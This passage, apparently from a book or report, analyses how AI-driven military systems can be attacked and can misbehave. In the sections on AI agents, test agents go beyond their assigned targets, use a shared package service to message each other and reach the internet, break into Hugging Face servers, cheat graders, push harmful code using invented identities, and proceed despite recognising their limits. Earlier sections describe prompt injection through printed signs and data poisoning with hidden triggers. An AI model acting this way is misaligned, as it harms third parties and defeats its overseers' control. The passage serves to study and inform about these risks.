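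A misled recogniser might label a launcher as a bus, with a high score. The planning software wouldn't send a drone after a bus, so the launcher never reaches the officer's list. A heat or radar sensor should catch the mistake, because a pattern printed to mislead an ordinary camera won't normally reproduce a bus's engine heat or radar reflection. A second drone with the same camera and network is a much weaker check.

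An attack can also start before the image reaches the recogniser. *Banshee* (2026) describes using sound to disturb the motorised mount that steadies a drone's camera, so that the tracking software loses its target or follows a different object. The researchers tested this on a real commercial-type drone whose software they could not inspect. They ran tests with the sound source touching the equipment, with it at a distance, and with the drone hovering at about five metres. Averaged over the bench and flight trials, the attack switched the target 79.1% of the time and disabled tracking 95.5% of the time. Hovering at five metres is an undemanding test. The researchers attributed the failures to outdoor noise, which made the attack harder, and not to any resistance in the tracker.

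Defences against drones also use learned models, some of which recognise a drone by the pattern of its radio transmissions. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), researchers transmitted a designed signal alongside a drone's normal communications to make such a detector miss the drone. The attack worked over the air at several distances, while random noise had almost no effect, as expected from the arithmetic above. But the researchers kept the drone on one fixed channel, and many drones hop between channels, which would make the attack harder.

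### Corrupted training data

Anyone who can alter a recogniser's training examples can alter the recogniser. This is called data poisoning. In its crude form, with thousands of wrong labels, it lowers accuracy and tests reveal it. A hidden trigger is much harder to find. Suppose a subcontractor who labels images marks every launcher with a certain symbol on its roof as a farm vehicle. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error over all the examples:

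average error = (error on honest examples + error on altered examples) / number of examples

A large network has enough adjustable values to reduce both parts of the sum, so it ends up recognising launchers except when the symbol is present.

In a data-poisoning attack, the false input enters during training, perhaps months before any flight, and engineers then copy the poisoned network to every drone. When a drone flies over a launcher marked with the attacker's symbol, its recogniser labels the launcher "farm vehicle" and the planning software leaves it alone. Standard accuracy tests are poor protection because, if testers try 10,000 new images and none contains the symbol, the poisoned network can score exactly as well as one trained on clean data.

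Engineers therefore have to check the images earlier, using records of who supplied and labelled each one. People who don't work for the supplier can also relabel a sample of its images. Engineers could also train a second network without one supplier's images and look for differences between the two networks' outputs on the same pictures, although this too works only if some of those pictures contain the trigger.

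### Links, updates and suppliers

An attacker who can insert messages into the drone group's data link can send a false target report without misleading a sensor. The report appears on the officer's map looking like any other. A malicious software update can do more damage, because it changes the code on every aircraft that installs it.

The usual check is cryptographic authentication. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed a single character, the tags won't match and the receiver discards the message. Digital signatures do a similar job for software updates. Both methods show where a message or update came from and that nobody has altered it since, but they can't show that the data is true or the software is safe. An attacker who controls a drone that holds the key can send false data with a valid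 tag, and if an attacker changes a supplier's code before the supplier signs it, the altered update will have a valid signature.

Authentication can also depend on the satellite signal. An attacker could record a genuine strike order and resend it the next day with its authentication tag intact, so receivers often reject messages with old time stamps. But a drone whose clock follows false satellite signals might accept the old order, or refuse a new one. Numbering the messages avoids this problem. An engineer who worked only on the data link could easily overlook the weakness, because it lies in the navigation receiver.

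Testers are starting to examine how an opponent could combine radio and cyber operations. The Pentagon's weapons test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), worked with the US Air Force on this and on weaknesses in transponders and data links, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The office also recommended security assessments of supply chains and of the "software factories" that produce military code.

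### Text that a planner takes as an order

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Some experimental robots use one as a planner. It receives a camera image and a written task, and it returns a command in words, such as "land on the left roof", which conventional software carries out. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe such a planner with one formula:

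y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) )

Here I is the image, p is the owner's written instruction and y is the command. The functions f_v and f_t turn the image and the instruction into the same kind of numbers, and the language model f_l processes them together. The formula does not distinguish the owner's instruction from words in the image, so a sign in front of the camera can work as an instruction. This is a form of prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in a language model's input.

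Burbano and colleagues tested signs on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5. They used an optimisation program to choose each sign's wording and appearance. In three tasks they added the signs to images digitally, and the rates below are for images the program had not used. In a fourth task they printed the signs and photographed them through the camera of a small robot car. Another car blocked the robot car's way, so the correct command was to stop. The table gives the percentage of images for which the model returned the answer the attacker wanted.

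| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing an emergency landing site (digital) | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Drone looking for a particular car (digital) | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Driving (digital) | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robot car, sign on the car ahead (printed) | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot car, sign beside the route (printed) | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

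Even with no sign present, InternVL gave the attacker's preferred driving command for a third of the images, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o gave better driving commands than InternVL without signs but was much easier to misdirect with them, probably because it reads text more accurately. The robot-car figures count commands that the models gave for photographs, not collisions.

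In a separate flight simulation, a drone had to choose between landing on a clear roof and one covered in debris. It chose the clear roof every time when there was no sign. When a sign on the debris-covered roof said it was safe to land, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

In these examples, the planner follows the text on the sign, and the control software carries out "proceed" because it is a valid command. In one test, GPT-4o's output included a warning that the car might hit something if it moved forward, but then cited the sign and gave the command to proceed. A simple program should check the planner's commands using a sensor that can't read text, such as a distance sensor. If the sensor detects a car just ahead, the program keeps the vehicle from moving, whatever the planner outputs.

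Other researchers have found much lower success rates. Samarakoon and Muthugala (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, ran 5,670 trials of a robot sorting task, using 20 signs, three physical layouts and three wordings of the owner's command. The signs succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Signs that claimed authority worked on all three models. Simple defences reduced the risk substantially, though each had a drawback.

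GPT-4o's rate was 27% in one study and around 90% in the other's printed tests. The tasks differed, and Burbano and colleagues had optimised their signs, so neither figure is a general rate for the model. All the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more or less resistant.

The drone group's recogniser isn't vulnerable to this attack, because it returns labels and can't follow written instructions. Burbano and colleagues make the same point about simple image-recognition networks. The problem arises when a force puts a language model in charge of planning, on the drone or at headquarters. For instance, an AI agent that summarises captured documents could read instructions that someone planted in them.

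### From the laboratory to the field

A sceptic could reasonably object that most of this happened in laboratories, and that distance, weather, movement and secrecy would defeat the attacker outdoors. Burbano and colleagues write that small pixel changes often fail in real-world conditions. A landing sign they designed for one exact view worked on 84% of the images used to design it but only 48% of new ones.

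Written signs are mainly a danger to drones that fly low or are about to land, because from high up the text is too small to read. From 1,000 metres, a downward-facing camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 4,000 pixels wide covers a strip of ground about 1,155 metres wide. Each pixel covers 29 centimetres, so a two-metre sign is 7 pixels across, which is too few for any model to read a sentence. From 50 metres, the same sign is about 139 pixels across and legible.

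If the camera has enough pixels to recognise the launcher, it also has enough to record the larger features of a pattern painted over the whole vehicle. Movement doesn't always help the defender either. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* reports that motion blur and changes of perspective can make a patch more effective. It also finds that researchers have tested most of the defences only in simulation or controlled laboratories. Any doubt about laboratory evidence for the attack therefore applies equally to the defences.

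The objection that attackers lack access is stronger for some systems than for others. Burbano and colleagues assumed an attacker who couldn't see inside the model but could send it trial images and knew the owner's standing instructions. Anyone can send trial images to a commercial model, but a classified one is harder to reach unless an enemy recovers an intact drone that carries it. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that avoids repeated trials on a working robot, since these may be impossible or arouse suspicion. The attacker chooses the text in advance, without any contact with the target system, and separately works out where to place it so that the camera will see it.

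The importance of an attack's success rate depends on how the drone responds to a single error. Suppose a sign misleads the model in 5% of images and the errors are independent. Over 20 images, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a 5% error rate is a serious weakness if one wrong answer is enough to start a dive. The attack will almost never work if the software requires the same answer in 15 of the 20 images. But errors in successive images of the same sign are far from independent, so this requirement would protect the drone less than the calculation suggests.

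None of the experiments above took place on a battlefield, so they can't show how often such attacks would succeed in war. The evidence is stronger for attacks on passwords, data links and networks, because professional testers have attacked real weapons and military networks for years.

### What weapon testers have found

Before about 2014, US weapons programmes tried to avoid cyber testing. They argued that there was nothing to evaluate because nobody had given them any cyber requirements, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Pentagon Weapons Full of Cyber Holes* (2018).

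In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found the same widespread weaknesses as the 2014 review that Vignard cited. Poor password management and unencrypted communications had helped testers take control of weapon systems with fairly simple tools, mostly unnoticed. OODA Loop's *GAO Vulnerabilities Plague Entire Generation of U.S. Weapons Systems* (2018) describes one case in which two people got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed some results as unrealistic. GAO thought that the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, partly because some programmes had never been tested.

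These findings are old and concern weapons then in development, so they don't describe any particular weapon in 2026. They are still relevant to whether complexity or ordinary engineering is to blame, because a bad password is an ordinary fault that can be fixed without a theory of complex systems.

Complexity plays a larger part in more recent findings. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reports that 49 assessments in fiscal 2022 showed radio-frequency attacks to be a serious new problem. The next year DOT&E reported that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio had critically disrupted missions. In its fiscal 2025 assessments, it found that connections between systems and networks magnify the risk from a local weakness, so an attacker who gets in with a password may be able to do damage beyond the first system. Shared cloud services had made military work more efficient but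 had also concentrated the risks of several missions in the same infrastructure.

DOT&E judged the survivability of 12 systems in fiscal 2025 and found six survivable, four not survivable and two partly survivable. The failures were mainly due to cyber weaknesses. The 50% pass rate is higher than the 30% rate over the previous nine years, but the sample is small. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more of the 12 systems would pass by chance about 12% of the time. DOT&E also doesn't choose systems at random, and survivability covers threats other than cyber attack.

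DOT&E also reported that its red teams, which imitate enemy hackers, are finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. Defences may have improved, or the teams may lack the resources to imitate a capable state; DOT&E asked for more money and people for them. On some weapons, cyber testers were not allowed to touch certain networks or subsystems. In nine tests of physical security, teams found weaknesses at several military sites that would have let an intruder reach the networks inside.

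These tests cover the five routes unevenly. DOT&E tests systems against cyber threats more often than against attacks through the electromagnetic spectrum, which include false navigation signals. In fiscal 2025, it was still developing its methods for testing machine-learning systems, and held working groups on how to assess them and what tools testers would need.

Commanders may not get much use from existing cyber findings. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes a Pentagon official who doubted that regional commands understand what the published findings mean for their own missions. For example, a brigade can't tell from a report of a flaw in a drone's data link whether the drone could still find the launchers.

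In June 2026 GAO reported that large staff cuts at the test office in 2025 had left the remaining employees with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. Electronic warfare was a particular gap, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, though it did not identify any weapon that had.

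## What changes when AI systems conduct the cyber operations?

The testers who took control of US weapons with simple tools were human, as is the cyber team that expects to freeze the enemy's radar display from 02:10 to 02:25 while the drones pass. An AI agent doing that team's job would choose each step based on what it found inside the enemy's network, so nobody could say at launch which computers it would alter.

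### Fixed code and agents

Conventional malware runs on written rules, as Patriot and Aegis do, and however many branches it contains, a programmer chose each one. An agent works in a loop. A language model receives a goal and returns a command, other software runs the command, and the result goes back to the model along with everything that came before:

next command = model(goal, all earlier commands and their results)

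An agent's path through an attack depends on the results it gets from the target network. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and the agent has three workable options at each. That gives 3³², or about 1.9 quadrillion, possible paths. Most will differ in trivial ways, but testers could try only a tiny sample. Richard and colleagues add that, once in service, an agent may pick tools and sources it never used in testing.

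Fixed code has also spread where its makers didn't want it. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, and it is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium-enrichment plant by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings. It also copied itself to around 100,000 computers in many countries. But its programmers had made it check for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers before sabotaging anything, so it did little harm to nearly all of those computers.

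NotPetya had no such check. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program in June 2017, according to the US and British governments. It made data on infected computers unrecoverable, and within hours it had spread to the Danish shipping line Maersk, the US drug maker Merck and the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

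Anyone who reads Stuxnet's code can find the check that limits what it attacks and know that it works the same way on every computer. An AI agent's limits often start as a sentence in its instructions, such as "affect only the air-defence network", which the model processes together with its goal and any text it reads during the operation. Engineers can add limits outside the model, such as a filter that allows connections to only a few addresses. But inside an enemy's network, they may not control any equipment that could run such a filter.

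An agent might still do less accidental damage than a worm like NotPetya because, unlike the worm, it could probably tell a hospital from a bank by reading file names and emails. That helps only if the agent then leaves the hospital alone, and incidents in 2026 provide some evidence on whether agents do.

### From contest machines to simulated networks

In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between fully automatic hacking systems. As Vignard describes it, each machine had to find and patch flaws in its own software within seconds, a task that usually took people months, while looking for flaws in its opponents' software. The programs ran on a stripped-down operating system made for the contest. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a tournament against human teams and came last.

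DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, allowed language models and planted flaws in real open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse). It rewarded teams for finding and repairing flaws, and they did not attack each other. By DARPA's count, the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

Finding a flaw is only one part of breaking into a network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they carry out a whole attack on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In one range, The Last Ones, an AI agent must complete a 32-step attack on a company network. Human professionals take about 20 hours to do this, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Two other ranges are Cooling Tower, which simulates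 an industrial control system, and Zero Energy, which simulates a company with much stronger defences.

| Range | Reported in 2026 | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April | Claude Mythos Preview | none |
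| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | none |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs per version are too few to show that a version with 6 successes is better than one with 3. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of success, a gap that large would appear in about one comparison in four. Even a real doubling of the success rate wouldn't require a much better model. If all 32 steps had to succeed in turn, each with the same independent chance of success, raising that chance from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the chance of finishing from 30% to 60%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so this calculation only illustrates how a small improvement at each step can produce a large one overall.

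The first two ranges were also easy targets. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that they had no active defenders or security monitoring, and that agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Zero Energy is better evidence. Its designers did not plant a way in for attackers, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both Astra models still solved it in every completed run, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts. Twelve successes in twelve runs make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, since 0.78¹² is about 5%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

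AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and neither people nor AI responded to alarms. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems from the start. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But the NCSC thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British business networks unaided.

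The testing company Irregular gave AI models challenges that used real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top tier.

None of these results shows that an agent could freeze a military radar display. An air-defence network may have no internet connection, and its crew might notice that something was wrong. Cooling Tower is the closest comparison because it involves controlling physical equipment.

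### Agents that left their assigned targets

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, but with controls meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents could still reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to leave each other messages and then to get onto the internet. By 11 July they were breaking into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to look for solutions to their tasks.

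Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating. According to their written reasoning, they carried on because they thought the grading software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the software didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

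The package service was the kind of unintended link that Perrow described, but ordinary failures also contributed. An OpenAI team saw some of the messages and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp the significance of what the team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed signs, and under Perrow's strict rule an ignored warning means this was not a normal accident. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, about a week after the agents got into Hugging Face. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the account of the earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

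Some agents identified the limit. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal. Another hesitated over the same problem, and a fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this exchange to show that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a different failure from the same month. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two cyber ranges. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person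 refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would stray elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents reused accounts left by earlier ones. AISI's design also contributed. Some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, and AISI hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. But in some runs the agents strayed even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Scientific American points out that the agents didn't have to break out of anything, because AISI had left the internet open to them.

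Clear orders seem to help a great deal. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports AISI's later tests of Astra against simulated software projects outside its assignment. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they forbade it. At the lower rate, a force running a thousand agents would still expect about four to attack targets outside their assignment.

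In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the limits in its written reasoning every time. It tried to ask permission in 81% of them, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Astra therefore did not always respect limits it had recognised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a more reassuring result from the company's own test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Because Astra scored 0% in this test and 12% in another, a buyer would need results from tasks close to the intended mission.

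### What carries over to armed forces

These rates of straying come from evaluations of civilian models, so they can't be applied to a military agent, which might have narrower training, tighter orders and operators who had studied the target. AISI also couldn't establish how far its agents behaved as they did because they believed the people they contacted were fictional.

The causes of the two incidents are more likely to apply to military operations. Both incidents involved difficult goals, persistent agents and connections that nobody had expected the agents to use. An offensive military agent would also have to run without the filters that stop public models from helping with attacks.

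The US Army plan that Biddle uncovered, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, is for such an agent. Its project page requires the tool to "operate with minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security, and the agents should report back as little as possible, copy themselves to nearby devices and erase themselves afterwards. These features help an agent stay hidden, since the enemy could notice any message it sends. But an agent that sends little and deletes itself could leave its operators with almost none of the detailed records that let OpenAI and AISI work out what their agents had done.

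The Army's public statements describe a more cautious approach. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that agents were taking on roles in running, defending and attacking networks, and that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop" (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026)). He also said that the command would reduce the agents' guardrails step by step and that none of the agents had strayed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. Outsiders cannot check whether any have. Eubank's statement about human oversight and the ECHOTRIBBLE documents can both be accurate, because he was describing current work and the documents describe a planned tool.

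There is no public confirmation that any armed force has let an AI agent attack an enemy network on its own. Such operations are secret, so the lack of confirmation is weak evidence that none has. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, but does not identify the attackers or specify how much of the work AI did.

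The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons offers no guidance on AI-conducted cyber operations because it excluded cyber systems. People familiar with the drafting told Vignard that the exclusion was a practical choice, since covering cyber systems would have delayed urgently needed rules for robotic weapons.

### An agent sent against the radar

Suppose headquarters gives the cyber team's task to an agent. The agent finds that the display is well protected, but the display's data passes through a telephone company's exchange. The agent shuts down equipment at the exchange, and the display freezes on time. The agent then reports success and erases itself.

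The exchange also carries the local mobile network. Three of the twelve drones use that network as a backup when jamming blocks their own link, and the ambulance service in the nearest town also uses it. The officer at headquarters sees three drones disappear from the map and reasonably blames enemy jamming. If the brigade has authorised drones to attack without approval when they lose contact, the officer no longer decides whether those three attack, because the brigade's own cyber agent cut their backup link.

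The agent could cause more harm if it froze the display by corrupting flight data. Air-defence crews use this data to tell airliners from military aircraft, so the damage might last longer than the fifteen minutes and endanger a civilian flight.

A human team could make either mistake. But someone who knew about the backup link would probably ask before shutting down a telephone exchange, and would at least know afterwards what had happened. For the agent to have the same chance, headquarters would have to give it a list of the networks friendly forces rely on. An enemy who captured a copy of the agent might then be able to read the list.

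### Defence at machine speed

Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands US Air Forces Cyber, argues that agents now compress months or years of preparation into "minutes and seconds", so defences must move just as fast (ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*). The Zero Energy runs were much slower. Their median time was 15.4 hours, and The Jakarta Post gives a time of just over five hours, presumably for the fastest run. A human team could stop an attack that long if they noticed it.

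The ability to make many attempts is a stronger argument for automating cyber operations than speed. At $168 a run, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, and an attacker could run many of them at once. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC expects openly available models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, which would give many more attackers the means to do this. Weak passwords and other ordinary faults in weapons would then matter more, because searching for them would cost little.

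AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which covers joint work with the NCSC, suggests using AI to harden systems, detect attacks and automate the response. The evidence of benefit is strongest for hardening. The AI Cyber Challenge showed that automated systems can find and repair real flaws, and people can check a repair before relying on it. Businesses can try to follow the NCSC's advice to patch within hours, but an armed force may have to retest a weapon after each change and can't easily patch a drone in flight.

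The advantage to defenders also shrinks if attackers have the same tools. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, predicts that the contest between them would then shift to areas where people still add something AI can't, including cyber operations with physical effects. That shift would directly affect armed forces that combine drones with cyber operations.

There is little evidence that AI detects malicious cyber activity well. An Army official said that Panoptic Junction, the service's AI monitoring platform, detects malicious activity about 90% of the time, The Vanguard USA reports. The figure comes from the platform's owner and leaves out false alarms. For example, if a network produces a million events a day and 100 are malicious, the platform would catch 90 of them. If it also raised false alarms on 0.1% of the harmless events, there would be about 1,000 false alarms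 a day, and about 11 of every 12 alarms would be false.

An automated defence might act on a false alarm that an analyst would dismiss. The Army's Project Griffin, which drew 108 submissions in a week, aims to build agents that can respond to threats without immediate human intervention. In the drone group, twelve aircraft suddenly sending reports from enemy territory could look like an intrusion. If a defensive agent responded by disconnecting the planning software at 02:12, headquarters would be unable to reroute the drones should the radar come back early. The Army hasn't yet decided which actions its agents may take without human approval.

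## What happens when automated systems react to one another?

When the defensive agent disconnects the planning software at 02:12, the drones lose contact with headquarters. Their onboard software may respond by raising transmitting power and trying other channels. If the agent treats the extra traffic as more evidence of an intrusion, it will block more of the network, and the drones will increase their attempts to reconnect.

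Engineers call this feedback. A system's output changes its surroundings, and that change becomes its next input. Damping feedback shrinks a disturbance on each pass, and reinforcing feedback enlarges it.

### Loops inside one force

Suppose the brigade also protects its headquarters with an automatic jammer, which transmits noise whenever its receiver picks up strong drone signals. The surviving drones fly home at 03:00. The jammer detects them and transmits, which weakens their links, so their radios raise power to compensate. The jammer's software is programmed to treat a stronger signal as a closer drone, so it raises power too. The jammer has the more powerful transmitter, so the drones lose their links. They are programmed to fly straight home when this happens, which brings them closer to the jammer.

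Engineers could program the jammer to leave friendly frequencies alone, but an enemy drone on the same frequencies would then get through.

Two cyber defences can provoke each other in the same way. One scans any computer it doesn't recognise. The other, on a neighbouring unit's network, treats scanning as an attack and responds by changing its computers' addresses. The first defence now finds more computers it doesn't recognise, so it scans more. Both defences would have done well in a test against a real intruder.

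The nearest real case involved interference but not a full feedback loop. According to Scharre, radio interference, possibly from an unusual arrangement of radars, probably created the false missile track that led to one of the Patriot's friendly-fire shootings in 2003. A single force can at least look for such problems by running its own equipment together before a war, and not doing so is an ordinary engineering failure.

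### Two rules that each look stable

Opponents keep their software secret because, as Scharre points out, an enemy who can predict a system's behaviour can exploit it. This means they can't test their systems together.

The following example uses invented numbers. Countries A and B each have software that sets an alert level, which might stand for the number of drones on patrol near the border. A's software sets its level at 1.2 times B's. B's software answers at 0.9 times A's. If B starts at 10, its level after n full exchanges is:

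10 × (1.2 × 0.9)ⁿ = 10 × 1.08ⁿ

| Exchange | A's level | B's level |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| 9 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| 60 | 1,125 | 1,013 |

The level doubles in about nine exchanges and grows about a hundredfold in sixty, although no one has attacked anyone.

Neither side would find this growth by testing its own software against a fixed input, because it depends on the product of the two multipliers and each side knows only its own. If A's testers hold B's level at 10, A's software goes to 12 and stays there. If B's testers hold A's level at 10, B's software settles at 9, which looks like de-escalation.

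A's engineers could simulate B, but they would have to guess its multiplier. If they guess 0.8, multiplying it by A's 1.2 gives 0.96, and after sixty exchanges the simulated level has fallen to about 9% of where it began. The level grows if B's multiplier is above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, so a small error in A's intelligence about B's software can make the simulation show a decline when the real systems would escalate.

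A cap stops the growth even if only one side has it. If A's software can't go above 50, A reaches that limit at the twentieth exchange and B settles at 45. But both sides then stay at four or five times the original level, because nothing in either rule brings them down.

A delay slows the rise without changing the multiplier. At one exchange a second, the hundredfold rise takes a minute. If A's software waits ten minutes before each change, the same rise takes ten hours.

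A human check is harder to assess. Suppose A's software needs an officer's approval to go above 20. It first tries to do so at the eighth exchange, when B has already risen from 10 to about 17. An officer who realises that B may only be responding to A could cut A's multiplier to 1.1, and the levels would slowly fall, since 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. An officer who thinks B is preparing to attack will approve the increase. The check therefore helps only if the officer knows that A's own software may have caused B's rise.

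Real systems respond to several things at once, ignore small changes, and may react strongly at one level of intensity and weakly at another. A loop that escalates at low intensity may die out at high intensity, or the reverse.

### The $23 million textbook

A loop of this kind ran on Amazon in the spring of 2011, when two booksellers were each offering a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology text, for over a million dollars. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, found the pattern by checking the page daily. Once a day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later, the second seller's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Together, these changes raised both prices by roughly 27% a day, doubling them about every three days.

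Each rule made some commercial sense. The first seller presumably wanted its copy to be slightly cheaper than any other. Eisen guesses that the second seller didn't own a copy and planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in, so it had to charge more. Neither had added a check for unreasonable prices.

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day the first seller's copy cost $106.23, and the second seller's software set its price at $134.97. If the climb had begun at about that price, it would have gone on for 51 days without anyone checking it. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April, presumably because somebody had reset it without changing the pricing rules.

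Eisen and the people he talked to immediately started thinking about how to exploit sellers whose prices they could predict to five digits. An enemy would also look for ways to exploit an automated military system if it could predict how that system would react.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

A faster and more expensive example occurred in the stock market on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of leading American shares lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, is the official account.

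The market was already nervous about economic news from Europe. One firm then used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by one of the regulators' commissioners (Chilton, 2010). E-Mini futures track the S&P 500 share index. The program based its selling pace on trading volume in the previous minute and ignored price and time, according to passages of the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

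High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, began trading E-Mini contracts with one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with (FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*). Volume was high even though there was hardly any net buying, and a program that uses volume as its cue to sell would sell faster in response. The E-Mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

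How much of the crash came from this interaction is still in dispute. Scharre notes that American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market in 2015, and that independent research suggests several causes combined. The selling program also had a plain design fault, since its owner could have made it adjust to price but did not. The episode therefore supports both sides of the argument about complexity, because a badly specified program started the trouble and other people's programs, which the firm could not test against, made it worse.

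### Why war has no circuit breaker

Afterwards the regulators introduced circuit breakers. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the original rule, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes across all US markets if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The breakers limit sudden falls but do not prevent them. Scharre reports that a handful trip on an ordinary day, and that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015.

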